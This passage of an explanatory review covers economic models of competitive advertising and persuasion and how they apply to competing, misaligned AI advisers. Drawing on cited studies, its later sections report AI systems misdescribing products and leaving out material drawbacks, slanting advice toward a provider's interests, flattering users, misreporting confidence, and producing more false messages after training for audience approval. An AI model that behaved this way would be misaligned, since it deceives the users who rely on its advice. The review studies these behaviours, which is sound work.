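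With a product worth 4, the two errors cancel, and reaching one more buyer is worth 1.33 to both the firm and society. The benefit to society falls to 1 if the product is worth 3, so firms advertise too much, and rises to 1.67 if it is worth 5, so they advertise too little. By Brekke and Kuhn's conditions, this equilibrium exists only for values between 3 and 5. When advertising is cheap enough for both firms to reach everyone, they advertise slightly too much, because the last messages go to people who already know about the rival. For the product worth 4, stopping at 93% of buyers would raise total welfare from 3.25 to 3.27.

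Grossman and Shapiro allowed for more than two firms and concluded that markets produce too much advertising. But *On the existence of the competitive equilibrium in Grossman and Shapiro (1984)* (Creane, 2020) found that most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations were not equilibria, because a firm could profit by cutting its price sharply. With more than four firms, the equilibrium requires at least 96% of buyers to receive a message. The two-firm version of the model does not have this problem.

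### When cheap AI messages would do the same

An AI persuader that explains products cheaply resembles a fall in *a*, provided its messages are true and buyers did not already have the information. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024 that fit the second condition. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% among shoppers who would otherwise have had no such help. Across the retailer's AI tools, inexperienced shoppers responded most, and returns and ratings did not get worse. However, Fang and colleagues could not separate information from persuasion. They held prices fixed, so the experiments can't show whether AI messages lower mark-ups.

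These models assume that informative advertising is accurate, but that assumption is less safe for AI systems. *AgenticShop* (2026), a test of AI systems that search for the buyer, found that some described products as within budget when they were not. A buyer can catch a wrong price at the checkout, but may discover only after delivery that the description left out a reason the product doesn't suit them. In an example from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a small language model trained on human ratings of its answers acted as a shop's chatbot. It recommended the cheapest of three vacuum cleaners as great value and gave the correct price of $268, but didn't mention that the machine was heavy and noisy or that a light, quiet one cost $34 more.

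Even accurate information about fit may not lower prices. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) finds that lower search costs help consumers, but that more informative search may help or hurt them when sellers can adjust their prices. Shoppers who screen more carefully get better matches, but each seller then faces weaker competition and may charge more.

Buyers also stop gaining from cheaper advertising once everyone is informed. In the two-firm model with t = 1, this happens when the advertising cost parameter a falls to 0.5. If advertising then becomes free, the mark-up stays at 1 and each firm's profit rises from 0.25 to 0.50. A firm that wants more customers then has to cut its price, improve its product or turn to combative advertising.

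## Rival drug makers deciding what to reveal

In the models of informative advertising, sellers choose how many people to reach, but every message tells the whole truth about the product. Real sellers also choose which facts to look for. A drug company that must publish every trial it runs can still decide which trials to run.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) find that rivals solve this problem only under certain conditions. Many people expect rivals to solve it because each has a reason to reveal what the other would rather hide. Gentzkow and Kamenica trace this belief through free-speech law, limits on media ownership and courts in which two sides argue against each other.

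### One prosecutor and one judge

In economists' terms, the sender chooses what information to provide, and the receiver acts on it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show how much a single sender can gain without lying. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results in full.

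Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits them all. If the investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the test works, but still convicts all 60 because a flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

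The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases by convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. The judge would also have been right in 70 cases by acquitting everyone, so the evidence helped only the prosecutor.

This works because the prosecutor chooses the test before knowing the result and can't hide or alter it afterwards. Fixing a communication policy in advance is called commitment. An AI developer does something similar by deploying a trained model, since training shapes the model's answers before any user asks a question.

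### Adding a defence lawyer

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal whatever the truth is. Alone, this lawyer would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone. When the prosecutor and the defence lawyer can both run any test they like, the judge learns the truth in every case.

If the judge is about to convict a group of defendants that includes innocent people, the defence gains by running a test that clears the innocent. If the judge is about to acquit a group that includes guilty people, the prosecutor gains by running a test that exposes the guilty. One side or the other therefore always wants to add evidence until the judge can tell every guilty defendant from every innocent one, which raises the number of right verdicts from 70 to all 100.

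Rivalry brings out less information when the senders both want to hide the same thing. In another version, the defendant has confessed to terrorism, and the open question is whether the CIA used torture to get the confession. Both lawyers would rather keep the answer from terrorist groups. A number c measures the strength of this concern. At c = 16, rivalry guarantees only that the judge ends up at least 75% sure one way or the other. When c is above 25, neither lawyer wants to reveal anything.

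Similarly, rival firms expose faults in each other's products more readily than faults their products share. In an example with two firms, either both products are good, both are bad, or only the second is good. The buyer always finds out whether only the second is good, because the firms have opposite interests on that point. But the buyer may not find out whether both are good or both are bad, because each firm wants the buyer to think its own product is good.

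### When rivalry cannot reduce information

*Competition in Persuasion* gives a general condition for rivalry to be safe. It compares what rivals reveal with what they would reveal if they maximised their combined profit, as a cartel or merged company would.

A sender can always add evidence but cannot remove what others have revealed. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a situation Blackwell-connected, after the mathematician David Blackwell, if each sender can always add the missing evidence alone. Whatever the other senders have revealed, and whatever more informative body of evidence all the senders could produce together, each sender must have a test that brings the total to exactly that body of evidence.

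When this condition holds, rivals never reveal less than a cartel would. If they did, at least one of them would earn more under the cartel's choice, because that choice earns the senders more in total. That sender could gain by adding the missing evidence alone, so the rivals would not be in equilibrium. When the condition fails, there are always some preferences for which rivals reveal less than a cartel.

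The condition can fail because each sender can produce only limited evidence. Suppose one company sells genetically modified food and another sells food without it. Doubts about safety cost the first company more than they earn the second, so together the two would gain from settling the question. If one company's research is enough to settle it, the first company does that research. If neither company can settle it alone, the first does all the research it can and the second does none, whereas a merged company would have used the capacity of both.

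Even when the condition holds, rivalry can leave the receiver worse off by bringing out less important facts. Suppose two senders would happily answer an important question, but not if a minor one is answered too. If they colluded, they would answer only the important question. But if they compete and each expects the other to answer the minor question, neither wants to answer the important one.

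The theory also assumes that tests are free. If they cost money, each sender may wait for another to pay. It assumes that the senders move at the same time, whereas in a debate with turns, a sender might keep quiet for fear of the reply. It also assumes that the receiver takes in everything, so no sender can bury a rival's evidence under useless messages.

In the 2016 paper, senders see their own results privately and may withhold them. The outcomes are the same as if they had to publish every result, provided the receiver knows which tests the senders ran and they can prove what they found.

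### Two drug companies that both keep quiet

In the best-known example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of patients. Responding to one drug makes a patient no more or less likely to respond to the other. Half the patients always buy whichever drug is more likely to work for them. The other half buy that drug only if its chance of working is above 50%. Each company can either publish a test that tells every patient whether its drug will work for them or publish nothing.

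If neither company publishes, the cautious patients buy nothing and the others split evenly between the drugs. If only company A publishes, 20 out of every 100 patients learn that A's drug works for them, and all 20 buy it. The other 80 learn that it doesn't, and the 40 of them who always buy something turn to company B, whose drug still has a 20% chance of working.

The table gives the results for 100 patients.

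| Who publishes | A's sales | B's sales | Patients who get a drug that works well for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Only A | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Only B | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Both | 34 | 34 | 36 |

Each company does better by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does (25 against 20, or 40 against 34), so neither publishes. This is a prisoner's dilemma that hurts patients as well as the companies. Only 10 patients get a drug that works well for them, compared with 36 if both companies published.

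A merged company would publish both tests, because it would then sell to 68 patients instead of 50. In slides on the same work, Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that blocking the merger would leave patients with less information. But the example leaves out prices, and a merged company might charge more.

The condition fails here because each company can test only its own drug. When neither has published, company A can't produce the results for B's drug, so it can't produce all the evidence that the two could produce together.

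Letting each company test the other's drug solves the problem. Publishing the results for B's drug raises A's sales from 25 to 40 if patients know nothing about A's drug, and from 20 to 34 if they have already seen the results for A's drug. Each company therefore publishes the other's results, and patients see the results for both drugs. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that drug companies occasionally advertise trials that show a rival's side effects. The comparative painkiller advertisements described earlier cost the brands a great deal, but a ban on all such advertising would also stop patients from getting information this way.

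A rule that forced both companies to publish would work too. Each would sell to 34 patients instead of 25, so both would have reason to support it.

### What changes with more sellers

With more companies, at least one publishes, even if each can still test only its own drug. If three companies all stayed silent, each would sell to about 17 patients. A company that published alone would sell to 20, so each has a reason to publish if the others don't. In equilibrium, one of the three publishes. With four to seven companies, all but one do. The last stays silent because it can sell to the patients who always buy something and have learned that none of the other drugs works for them. With eight companies, too few of these patients are left, so each company sells more by publishing, whatever the others do.

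Hwang, Kim and Boleslavsky (2022), in *Competitive Advertising and Pricing*, prove a more general result of this kind. In their model, each seller decides how much buyers can learn about its own product, and every buyer must buy from someone. If there are enough sellers and they all charge the same price, they all reveal everything.

Suppose each of ten products is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to a given buyer, and nine of the sellers reveal everything. If the tenth reveals nothing, every buyer expects its product to be worth 0.5. It then wins a buyer only if all nine rival products are worth less than that, which happens about 0.2% of the time. If it reveals everything, it wins one buyer in ten. With so many rivals, a product that seems average to everyone rarely wins a buyer, so the seller does better by letting buyers find out whether they love it.

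In general, let F(v) be the probability that a product is worth less than v to a buyer. With n sellers, a product worth v beats all its rivals with probability

F(v)ⁿ⁻¹

Full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when this curve is convex, meaning it never gets less steep as v rises. With enough sellers, the curve is convex for any reasonably smooth F.

Full disclosure can require many sellers. In one example, where values run from 0 to 3 and most products suit a given buyer poorly, it takes 22. With three sellers, buyers learn a product's exact value only if it is below 0.36. With seven, that cutoff rises to 1.50. Above the cutoff, sellers blur the difference between good and excellent matches.

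More disclosure doesn't always help buyers, because it can change prices. In a two-seller example from Hwang and colleagues, values run from 0 to 1, and the probability that a product is worth less than v is v raised to the power α. A lower α means more poor matches. The table compares letting the sellers choose what to reveal with requiring them to reveal everything.

| | Price, sellers choose | Price, full disclosure | Consumer surplus, sellers choose | Consumer surplus, full disclosure |
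|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.494 | 0.158 | 0.149 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.278 | 0.125 | 0.268 |

At α = 0.9, the rule gives buyers better matches but raises prices enough to leave them worse off. At α = 0.6, buyers get both better matches and lower prices. In another version of the paper, Hwang and colleagues conclude that requiring more disclosure can even lower total welfare.

### An experiment in which senders could lie

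All these models rule out false statements, but the experiment in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) allowed them. In it, 192 students at the University of Trento in Italy played 30 rounds in groups of two senders and one decision-maker.

In each round, a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and showed it only to the senders. The decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive ("black") or negative ("red"), and earned 600 points for a right answer and 200 for a wrong one. One sender earned 1,200 points if the decision-maker chose black and 400 for red, and the other sender's payoffs were reversed. A hundred points were worth one euro.

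Senders could report any number in the range, but they lost about 8.3 points for each unit their report differed from the truth. In some sessions, only one sender reported while the other watched. In the rest, both sent private reports to the decision-maker.

In theory, the decision-maker could always have been right, even with one sender. A sender loses 800 points for a lie of 96 units, and 800 points is the most a sender can gain by changing the decision. Suppose the decision-maker chose black only after a report of at least 96 from the sender who wanted black. That sender would not exaggerate a negative number to 96, because the lie would lose more than 800 points. The sender would exaggerate a small positive number to 96, because that lie would lose slightly less than 800. But the theory also allows equilibria in which senders mislead the decision-maker, so it could not predict whether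 a second sender would help.

In practice, a second sender made little difference to decisions, which were right 72.2% of the time with one sender and 74.0% with two. Truthful reports made up 56.5% of all reports with one sender and 49.2% with two. Each sender spent about as much on misreporting in both versions, so total spending on it roughly doubled with two senders. The table shows average points per group in each round, calculated from these results.

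| | One sender reports | Both report |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker's earnings | 489 | 496 |
| Senders' earnings before the cost of misreporting | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cost of misreporting | 86 | 182 |
| Total | 2,003 | 1,914 |

Albertazzi and colleagues found that total welfare and each sender's earnings fell significantly at the 5% level, but the change for decision-makers was not significant. The estimated loss was largest when the number was near zero, where a small lie could change its sign.

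If nobody had been able to send a report, decision-makers would have guessed and earned 400 points on average, and the group's total would have been 2,000. Two senders therefore left the group worse off than no reports would have, because the decision-maker gained 96 points from their reports but the senders spent 182 on misreporting. This comparison depends on the stakes the researchers chose. If a right answer had been worth 800 points more than a wrong one instead of 400, and everyone had behaved the same way, two senders would have been slightly better for the group than no reports, though still worse than one sender.

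The costs of lying also helped decision-makers. Albertazzi and colleagues show that without them, decision-makers would learn nothing in any equilibrium of this game. That is a concern with AI persuaders, which face no such costs unless lying brings legal penalties or damages their reputation. Reputation played no part in the experiment, because the researchers formed new groups every round.

The results differ from the theory of rival tests partly because the senders could lie. In that theory, the defence can always run a test that disproves a prosecutor's false claim. In the experiment, the second sender could only add another claim. Decision-makers were right 95% of the time when the two reports pointed to the same colour, but only 49% of the time, about the same as chance, when the reports disagreed.

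Decision-makers also made mistakes, unlike the receiver in the theory, who draws every correct inference. Some ignored reports they should have believed, and others believed reports they should have doubted. But doing better would not have been easy. The published figures imply that the average of the two reports pointed to the right colour in only about 71% of rounds, so following it would not have helped.

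Other experiments reviewed by Albertazzi and colleagues also suggest that the effect of competition depends on whether senders can lie. Where lies cost nothing, some researchers found that a second sender improved decisions and others found no gain. Agranov and colleagues studied sellers who each knew the quality of their own product and paid a cost for lying. Under competition, sellers lied more often and buyers became more credulous, which left both groups worse off. In an experiment by Sheth, senders could stay silent but could not lie. Competition led them to reveal significantly more, and receivers were better off, though senders still withheld some information.

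## One user advised by several misaligned AI systems

The two drug companies in the last section kept quiet because each could test only its own drug. Suppose instead that several AI systems all know which drug would suit a patient, but each has a reason to slant its advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a user of such systems ends up as well off as with one adviser whose goal is exactly the user's. They find that no system's goal has to be close to the user's, as long as some weighted combination of the systems' goals is.

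### Three drugs and three providers

Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults medical AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each system favours better treatments but also its own company's drug.

In an invented example, drug 1 is worth 0.40 to a patient, drug 2 is worth 0.25 and drug 3 is worth 0.15. Each provider cares about the patient's health as much as the doctor does, and gains another 0.20 if the doctor prescribes its own drug.

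| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Drug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the patient | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Worth to provider 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Worth to provider 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Worth to provider 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Average of the three providers | 0.467 | 0.317 | 0.217 |

Provider 2 prefers the wrong drug. But exactly one provider gets the 0.20 whichever drug the doctor picks, so the average of the three providers' goals is always the patient's value plus 0.067. Ranking the drugs by this average therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their value to the patient.

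Collina and colleagues call this condition market alignment. It requires that for every action a and every state of the world y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's payoff, and U₁ to U_k are the payoffs of the k providers. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, and c can be any constant. The state is whatever the user doesn't know, such as which drug suits this patient. ε is the largest remaining gap between the combined goal and the user's own. In the drug example, each weight is 1/3, c is −0.067, and ε is zero.

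### How competition removes the bias

Each provider first commits to a conversation policy, which determines how its system replies at every point in any conversation. The user learns what the policies are like, decides how to use them and then acts. A provider's payoff depends on what the user finally does, not on whose system gave the advice.

Suppose the three drugs are worth 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 to every patient, but which drug has which value varies at random, and only the providers know it. A doctor without advice gets 0.267 on average, and one with perfect advice gets 0.40. If provider 2 were the only adviser, it would recommend drug 2 unless drug 2 was the worst of the three, in which case it would recommend the best drug. The doctor would follow this advice because it is better than guessing.

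| Advice the doctor follows | Patient | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Provider 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 2's favourite policy | 0.350 | 0.383 | 0.483 | 0.383 |
| Honest advice | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 |

If the doctor can choose among all three providers, provider 1 can win the doctor by offering honest advice, which raises its payoff from 0.383 to 0.467. It might do even better with advice only slightly more honest than provider 2's, but another provider could then beat that offer. The three providers' payoffs always add up to three times the patient's value plus 0.20, so whenever the patient's value is below 0.40, at least one provider would gain by switching to honest advice.

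The general proof works the same way. Let V be the user's average payoff in some equilibrium, and V* the payoff with a perfectly aligned provider. Any provider could adopt the policy that an aligned provider would use, and the user would then get at least V*. In equilibrium no provider gains from doing so, which means that the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise either. Market alignment ties that average to the user's payoff, with an error of at most ε before the switch and ε after it:

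V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε

V ≥ V* − 2ε

This averaging works only if the outcome is the same no matter which provider switches. Collina and colleagues prove the result for two situations where that condition holds.

In one version, the user consults every provider, and an aligned provider could teach the user the best action. Once users know the best action, they take it, no matter who revealed it. In the other, the user tries every provider and then listens only to the one with the highest average payoff, so it can't matter which provider switched. The second version works even if conversations are too short to convey the best action, although V* is then lower.

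A further theorem covers users who choose imperfectly. The user honestly reports an estimate of each action's value at every step of the conversation, then picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated value). A higher λ means fewer mistakes. With three drugs, mistakes reduce the value of the user's choice by at most (ln 3)/λ on average, or 0.022 when λ is 50. The theorem also assumes that the user's information and the AI's are substitutes, so that having one makes the other less useful. Then a user and a provider who exchange estimates until they agree will both be close to the truth. It therefore matters little which provider switches, and the earlier proof still works with some extra error.

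That extra error makes the theorem useless as a practical assurance. With three drugs, it takes more than ten quadrillion rounds of conversation to keep just one of the error terms below 0.1 and the chance that the conversation fails below 5%. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might need far fewer rounds.

### Advice without competition

Consulting several providers with the right mix of goals isn't enough if they ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with another courtroom example. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's payoff is 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and it always equals the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's payoffs. A prosecutor who ignores the defence reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor runs a test that clears all the innocent and half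 the guilty. The judge averages 5/3, the same as with no evidence, instead of the 2 she would get if every verdict were right.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, measure how much a user can gain from a single misaligned adviser. The user tries to answer as many yes-or-no questions correctly as possible, while the AI knows the answers and tries to get as many yeses as possible. A garage's AI that advises drivers on repairs would be in this position. They prove that when the AI uses the policy that best serves its own goal, its advice removes at most half of the mistakes the user would have made alone. Someone who would get 70 out of 100 right alone gets at most 85 with the AI's advice. If the answers are unrelated, the user gains nothing. In a six-question example with related answers, the user gets 26% more right. By comparison, competition among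 AIs under exact market alignment would remove all the mistakes, provided the AIs can convey the answers.

### Do the goals of real AI systems combine this way?

Collina and colleagues tested the market alignment condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to simulate both the user and the providers. The user was represented by a prompt telling the model to judge like an everyday person with common sense, and the providers by a hundred rewordings of that prompt. The model rated 1,000 scenarios under each prompt, and the researchers looked for the weighted average of the providers' ratings that came closest to the user's. The mean squared error of that average was about 52% lower than that of the best single provider.

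For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the user's goal was the average rating that real people gave each film. The best weighted average of 100 AI raters cut the error by about 71%, or 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. Giving every rater the same weight did worse than using the best rater alone. This doesn't undermine the theorems, which require only that the weights exist, not that anyone in the market knows them.

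The guarantee depends on the error rather than its square, and by that measure both improvements are smaller. A 52% cut in mean squared error is about a 31% cut in the typical error. The theorems also use the largest gap over all actions and states, which can be far above the average. A reworded prompt is a mild kind of misalignment, though the researchers got similar results with more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst for ETHICS, or fans of different film genres for MovieLens.

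OpinionQA is a harder test because it compares individual Americans' answers to Pew surveys with those of nine language models. The researchers sampled 50 people from each of four surveys. The best weighted combination of models consistently matched people better than the best single model, and the match generally improved with more models.

None of these systems was competing for anything, so the researchers also simulated small markets with up to six providers and computed the worst equilibrium for the user. The user's outcome in that equilibrium never fell below the guaranteed level, and in some markets it equaled that level. In most cases, the user gained significantly when a second provider joined a market with one. These simulations check the theory's arithmetic, since the simulated providers behave as the theory assumes.

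Collina and colleagues also suggest why market alignment might arise without drug companies. If every developer aims at the user's goal and misses at random, the misses average out. Their formula gives the number of providers that is sure to be enough:

k > [ln(2 × number of actions × number of states) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With three drugs, six possible orders, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, it takes 1,316 providers. Even then the guarantee allows a loss of 0.10, when perfect advice is worth only 0.133 more than none. Fewer providers may be enough in practice, but a real market with a handful of leading developers can't rely on this argument.

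### Many users who want different things

The model so far has one user, or many with the same goal. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) allows users to have different goals, and each user picks one provider. It requires each provider's goal to split into separate parts, one for each user's action. It also requires each user's goal to be close to a weighted combination of the parts of the providers' goals that concern that user.

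This condition protects every user in every equilibrium if providers can tailor a separate policy to each user. If one user got poor advice, any provider could offer that user better advice without changing what the others receive, so the earlier proof applies to each user separately.

If each provider must use the same policy for every user, users may learn nothing. In a numerical version of the researchers' example, two users each choose among ten treatments, only one of which works. A user gets 0.90 from the right treatment, 0.10 from going without and nothing from a wrong treatment. Both providers know which treatment is right. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 finds the right treatment, and 2/3 if user 2 goes without. Provider 2 wants the reverse.

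If neither provider reveals anything, a guess is worth only 0.09, so both users go without and each provider gets 0.67. A provider that published the answer would inform both users, and its payoff would fall to 0.33. Silence by both providers is therefore an equilibrium, and users get 0.10 instead of 0.90. Publication by both is also an equilibrium, because if either went silent, users would get the answer from the other. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur.

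With tailored policies, provider 1 can inform user 1 alone, and provider 2 can inform user 2 alone.

| Who informs their favoured user | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only provider 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Only provider 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each provider does better by informing its favoured user, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma that helps users, unlike the one between the two drug companies, which hurt patients. Collina and colleagues compare it to a 1988 result by Jacques-Francois Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which competing firms that can set a separate price for each customer drive prices down to cost. Their own model has no prices, so it can't show whether tailored advice would still help users if a seller with few rivals also tailored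 its prices.

Using one policy for all users can be safe under a stricter condition, that each provider's goal is close to a weighted combination of users' goals. Then no provider wants to keep anyone ignorant. But a new user can remove this protection. In one example, a provider tells its only user everything until a second user arrives whom it would rather keep uninformed. It then tells neither of them anything, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. If providers tailor their policies to each user, a newcomer can't weaken the guarantee for existing users.

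Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users. Errors were 30% to 40% larger under the stricter condition. Its guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when some group gets little weight from every provider. For political groups and a single provider, this factor was about 7 with the best model and over 10,000 with the worst. Even with a factor of 7, an error of 0.05 could allow a loss of up to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more providers reduced the factor by orders of magnitude.

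Both papers' results also depend on what information the providers have in common. In the first, all providers have the same information. The second lets their information differ, but compares users' payoffs only with what an aligned provider could achieve using the information they all have. If each drug company has data only on its own drug, the companies have no information in common, and the guarantee is no better than what the doctor could manage alone. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study senders who each see a different part of the truth. They find conditions under which everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium, but these hold only when the senders' incentives are close enough.

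### When every provider leans the same way

Weights can cancel a bias that only some providers have, but not one that they all share. For example, suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Going untreated is worth 0.45 to half the patients and 0.20 to the rest, and the doctor can't tell which are which. Each provider still gains 0.20 from its own drug, and now also gains 0.10 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug.

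Suppose all three providers recommend the best drug to everyone and never mention going untreated. The doctor follows the advice, because going untreated is worth only 0.325 on average. Patients get 0.40, compared with 0.425 under perfect advice. The doctor would choose a provider that offered perfect advice, but that provider's payoff would fall from 0.567 to 0.508, because it would no longer sell to patients who don't need a drug. Honest advice from everyone is also an equilibrium, but competition no longer rules out the equilibrium in which every patient is told to take a drug.

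The same thing can happen in one of the markets that Collina and colleagues simulated. The user gets 0.92 for the right choice in each of three situations, and 0.78 for a safe choice that works fairly well in all of them. Two of the five providers get 0.70 from the safe choice and 0.10 from the right one. If only those two are in the market, neither gains by revealing anything, and the user stays at 0.78.

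The model leaves out a shared bias toward longer chats, because providers' payoffs depend only on the user's final action. A provider that earns money from each minute of conversation might drag out advice it could have given at once. If its rivals earn money the same way, no weighting of the providers' goals would remove that incentive.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems from different developers share biases. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines hiring decisions by ten families of models. Post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, made the models agree more with one another and coincided with fewer callbacks for older applicants. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If errors in developers' aims were as correlated,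 averaging across even a very large number of providers would reduce the typical error by only 9% to 14%. But forecasting errors are weak evidence about goals, and part of the correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Flattery is another candidate, particularly if developers train their models on audience approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to an AI model about a real conflict in their own lives. Those whose model validated them excessively became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, which gives every developer a similar reason to offer flattery. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that a sycophantic chatbot made the average participant's behaviour less polarised,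 so the harm isn't universal.

### When users misjudge providers

An honest provider can win users only if they notice that its advice is better. Suppose users' estimates of what each provider is worth to them can be wrong by up to η. The proof for users who pick one provider still works, but it guarantees only that they lose at most 2ε or 2η, whichever is larger. In the drug example, an η of 0.03 allows a loss of 0.06, almost half of what perfect advice is worth. A doctor who overrated provider 2's favourite policy by more than 0.05 would stay with it even if both rivals were honest.

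Users' ratings may not correct such mistakes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested several AI personas and found that how much users liked them did not match how reliably they kept to correct answers under pressure in conversation. Still, users did not rate the more sycophantic personas significantly higher than the ordinary model, so more flattery than usual may not win a provider many customers.

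*The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that misreports how confident it is of completing a task, and a user who decides whether to delegate it. Even a user who knows exactly how the agent distorts its reports can't recover the information that the distortion destroyed, and that lost information accounts for most of the harm. When fewer than 64% of agents can complete the task, a user who takes the reports at face value does worse than with no agent.

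### Policies that change after adoption

The guarantees assume that providers stick to the policies that users evaluated. Suppose a hospital signs a long contract with provider 2 because its advice is honest. Once the contract is in force, provider 2 can go back to the policy it prefers, which raises its own payoff from 0.467 to 0.483 and lowers the patients' from 0.40 to 0.35. Competition prevents this only if the hospital notices the change and leaving costs it less than 0.05 per patient.

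*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) rejects the assumption of commitment, on the grounds that language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders have verified. It uses Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and wants the user to act as if it were higher by an amount b. The user knows this and would discount any exact figure, so in equilibrium the adviser can only say which of several ranges the number falls in. There can be up to seven ranges when b = 0.01, but at most two when b = 0.12, so the user can learn only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

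Whether commitment or cheap talk is the better assumption depends on what users can check. An AI model's weights stay fixed between updates, so users and auditors can question it repeatedly and learn how it behaves, which is close to commitment. If the developer can change the system's instructions overnight, the situation is closer to cheap talk. Evidence that users can verify may partly replace commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who can hide results but not fake them often does as well as one who commits in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that this can fail when the receiver is unsure whether the sender can run extra tests. Both papers study a single sender. Collina and colleagues expect theoretical models without commitment to become more relevant as AI agents remember more between sessions and change over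 time.

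## Language models trained to win an audience

The guarantees in the last section depend on users being able to tell which AI system gives better advice. A developer who trains a model on people's approval learns only which message they preferred, and they may prefer a false one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more persuasive and, in most cases, produced more false or inflammatory messages. El and Zou blame competition for the audience, but their experiment tests training for approval more directly than it tests competition.

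### Three simulated contests

In the sales task, a model read an electronics product's Amazon description and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned a real candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and in the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. The instructions for every task required it to stay faithful to the source. El and Zou used 1,024 sources per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

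The two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, were small even for 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. Customers had to buy one of the two products, so a better pitch could take sales from the other product but could not increase total sales. They saw only the pitches, so they could not detect invented features.

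El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about the same source and the audience votes. The researchers discard the losing message and train the model to imitate the winning one, including the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character in the audience thought of the two messages. From a comment, the model might learn that a customer liked the mention of battery life but found the pitch too long, which it couldn't learn from a vote alone.

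### Gains and harms from the same run

After training, each model competed against its untrained version for the audience's votes, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after training, with the relative change in brackets.

| Task, model and training method | Win rate | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
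|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen, votes only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% (+57%) | |
| Sales, Qwen, votes and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | |
| Sales, Llama, votes only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% (+6%) | |
| Sales, Llama, votes and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) | |
| Elections, Qwen, votes only | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% (+22%) | 26.69% → 30.01% (+13%) |
| Elections, Qwen, votes and comments | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) |
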